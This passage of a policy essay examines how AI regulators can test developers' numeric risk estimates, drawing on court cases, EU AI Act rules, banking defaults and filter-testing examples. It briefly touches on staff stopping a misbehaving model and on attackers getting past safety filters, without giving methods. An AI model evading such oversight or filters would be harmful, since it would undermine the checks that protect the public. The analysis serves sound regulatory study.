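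An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that staff will notice and stop a misbehaving model within minutes. A regulator could ask for every test of that assumption, including those that had unfavorable results. It would also need to know about later changes, because a developer can give a model new tools or wider access after estimating the risk.

### Holding up in court

US courts have required regulators to show that a risk is large enough to justify a rule. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk. The lead opinion did not require certainty. It suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider 1 in 1,000 significant. An AI regulator with a similar burden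 might have to defend its own estimate of the risk.

Courts defer more to regulators on technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when weighing environmental effects, that buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. The Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That assumption was optimistic, but courts could uphold a cautious one by the same reasoning if the agency explained it and acknowledged the uncertainty.

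In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Since the company also sets its own limit on risk, the AI Office would find it easier to challenge a particular step in the estimate than the total. For example, judges can check a finding that the company counted a filter as 80% effective without testing it, but a claim that the risk is 1.2% rather than 0.2% invites a dispute between experts.

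A regulator can avoid some of these disputes by negotiating. Christoph points out that a developer may offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer might agree to vet its customers or retest a filter each month, without either side having to prove its estimate right.

### Challenging a figure with less expertise

The law can place the burden of proof on the developer, as proposed by Russell and by Wasil and colleagues. The regulator then has to explain only why the evidence does not support 0.2%, without offering a better number. This reduces the developer's advantage, because a company that withholds evidence weakens its own case. But officials still have to recognise a weak argument, and time pressure can cancel the benefit. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, longer than the two months between the releases of Opus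 5 and Opus 5.5. If a model could go on sale whenever the regulator missed a deadline, the regulator would have the burden of proof in practice.

A faster method is for the regulator to publish a cautious default value for an input, which the developer must use unless it has evidence for a better one. Banking rules have long set such values. Under one version of the Basel II approach described earlier, banks estimated only the chance that a borrower would default, and the rules set the resulting loss at 45% for most unsecured loans to companies. Basel III also limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement compared with a standard formula.

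In the previous section's example, the developer's 0.2% estimate came from 10 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting past its filters. If the default assumption is that an untested filter stops nobody, the estimate rises to 1%. To return to 0.2%, the developer has to show that the filter works. If independent testers got through in 60 of 400 realistic attempts, or 15%, the evidence would support the 20% figure with a small margin. The default applies from the day of release, so the regulator loses nothing by waiting for evidence. The developer would have to submit the results of all its tests, since it could otherwise run five and submit only the most favorable result.

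Too many cautious defaults produce a useless total. With 30 attempts, a 0.5% chance of success and no working filter, the same model would cause an expected 0.15 incidents a year, 75 times the developer's figure. Cautious defaults are most useful for inputs that the developer can test, such as safeguards. A central estimate makes more sense for the number of attackers, since governments hold better intelligence on that. The Code's recitals, as published by the Future of Life Institute, recognise the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. This would help the AI Office to defend a cautious default, though the Code doesn't set any.

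A regulator must also be willing to give up a default assumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency normally assumes that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. In 1998 it accepted evidence that chloroform was harmless below a certain dose, but it still set a goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. A federal appeals court struck down the goal in 2000 because the agency had not used the best available evidence.

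Officials can save more time by focusing on the few inputs that could change the decision. In the example, the risk would reach a limit of 0.5% only if attackers got past the filters half the time. Officials can check that by testing the filters, perhaps within days, without estimating the total risk. However, testing the filters would not reveal a scenario missing from the estimate, such as the model theft described in the previous section.

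The regulator's one informational advantage over developers is that it sees every company's filing and can compare them. If four companies report that 15–22% of attacks get past their filters and a fifth reports 2%, the regulator can tell within an afternoon that it should question the fifth. That company may really have better filters, so the gap only justifies a request for its test results. Comparison fails when all the companies make the same mistake. If every developer assumed that criminals would never combine two models, their estimates would agree but all be too low.

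Outside panels can supply expertise that a small office lacks. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Politis. Panel members would still need access to the developer's evidence, and those with other jobs may be slow to respond. A regulator could publish defaults and compare filings for every release, then send only the most doubtful cases to a panel.

### Whom do the numbers favour?

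Supporters of numeric estimates argue that they make it easier for a small regulator to challenge a developer. An office of 40 people can find little to dispute in a rating of "moderate", but if a developer calculates a figure from three inputs, the office can question each one. The Lewis committee could criticise the Reactor Safety Study in detail because the study included its calculations. Numbers can also help a regulator defend its own decisions. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often turn to quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them, because following a rule makes a decision look less arbitrary.

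Critics reply that mathematics can hide judgements that everyone ought to be able to debate. In a 1995 article on toxic chemicals, the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that US agencies presented policy choices as scientific results, partly to avoid criticism. An AI developer could do the same by reporting a median of 0.2% instead of a mean of 0.53%. That choice would look technical, but it partly determines how much weight the company gives to the worst outcomes. People who object to the release on moral grounds might have to hire a statistician to be heard.

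A large company can also build a model too complex for its regulator to check. If 20 analysts spend a year on a model with 500 inputs, three officials can't check it in a month, and they may accept the result. The company's figure could then be harder to challenge than a short written argument with an obvious gap.

A numeric estimate could help either the developer or the regulator, depending largely on whether outsiders can use the risk model behind it. A figure of 0.2% submitted without the model would probably help the developer, because it would look precise and critics could not test it. If the regulator had a working copy of the model, its staff could change the filter's failure rate from 20% to 50% and see the estimated risk rise to 0.5%. Campaigners and independent scientists could not run the same check if only the regulator had the copy, and the Code does not require companies to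 publish more than summaries.
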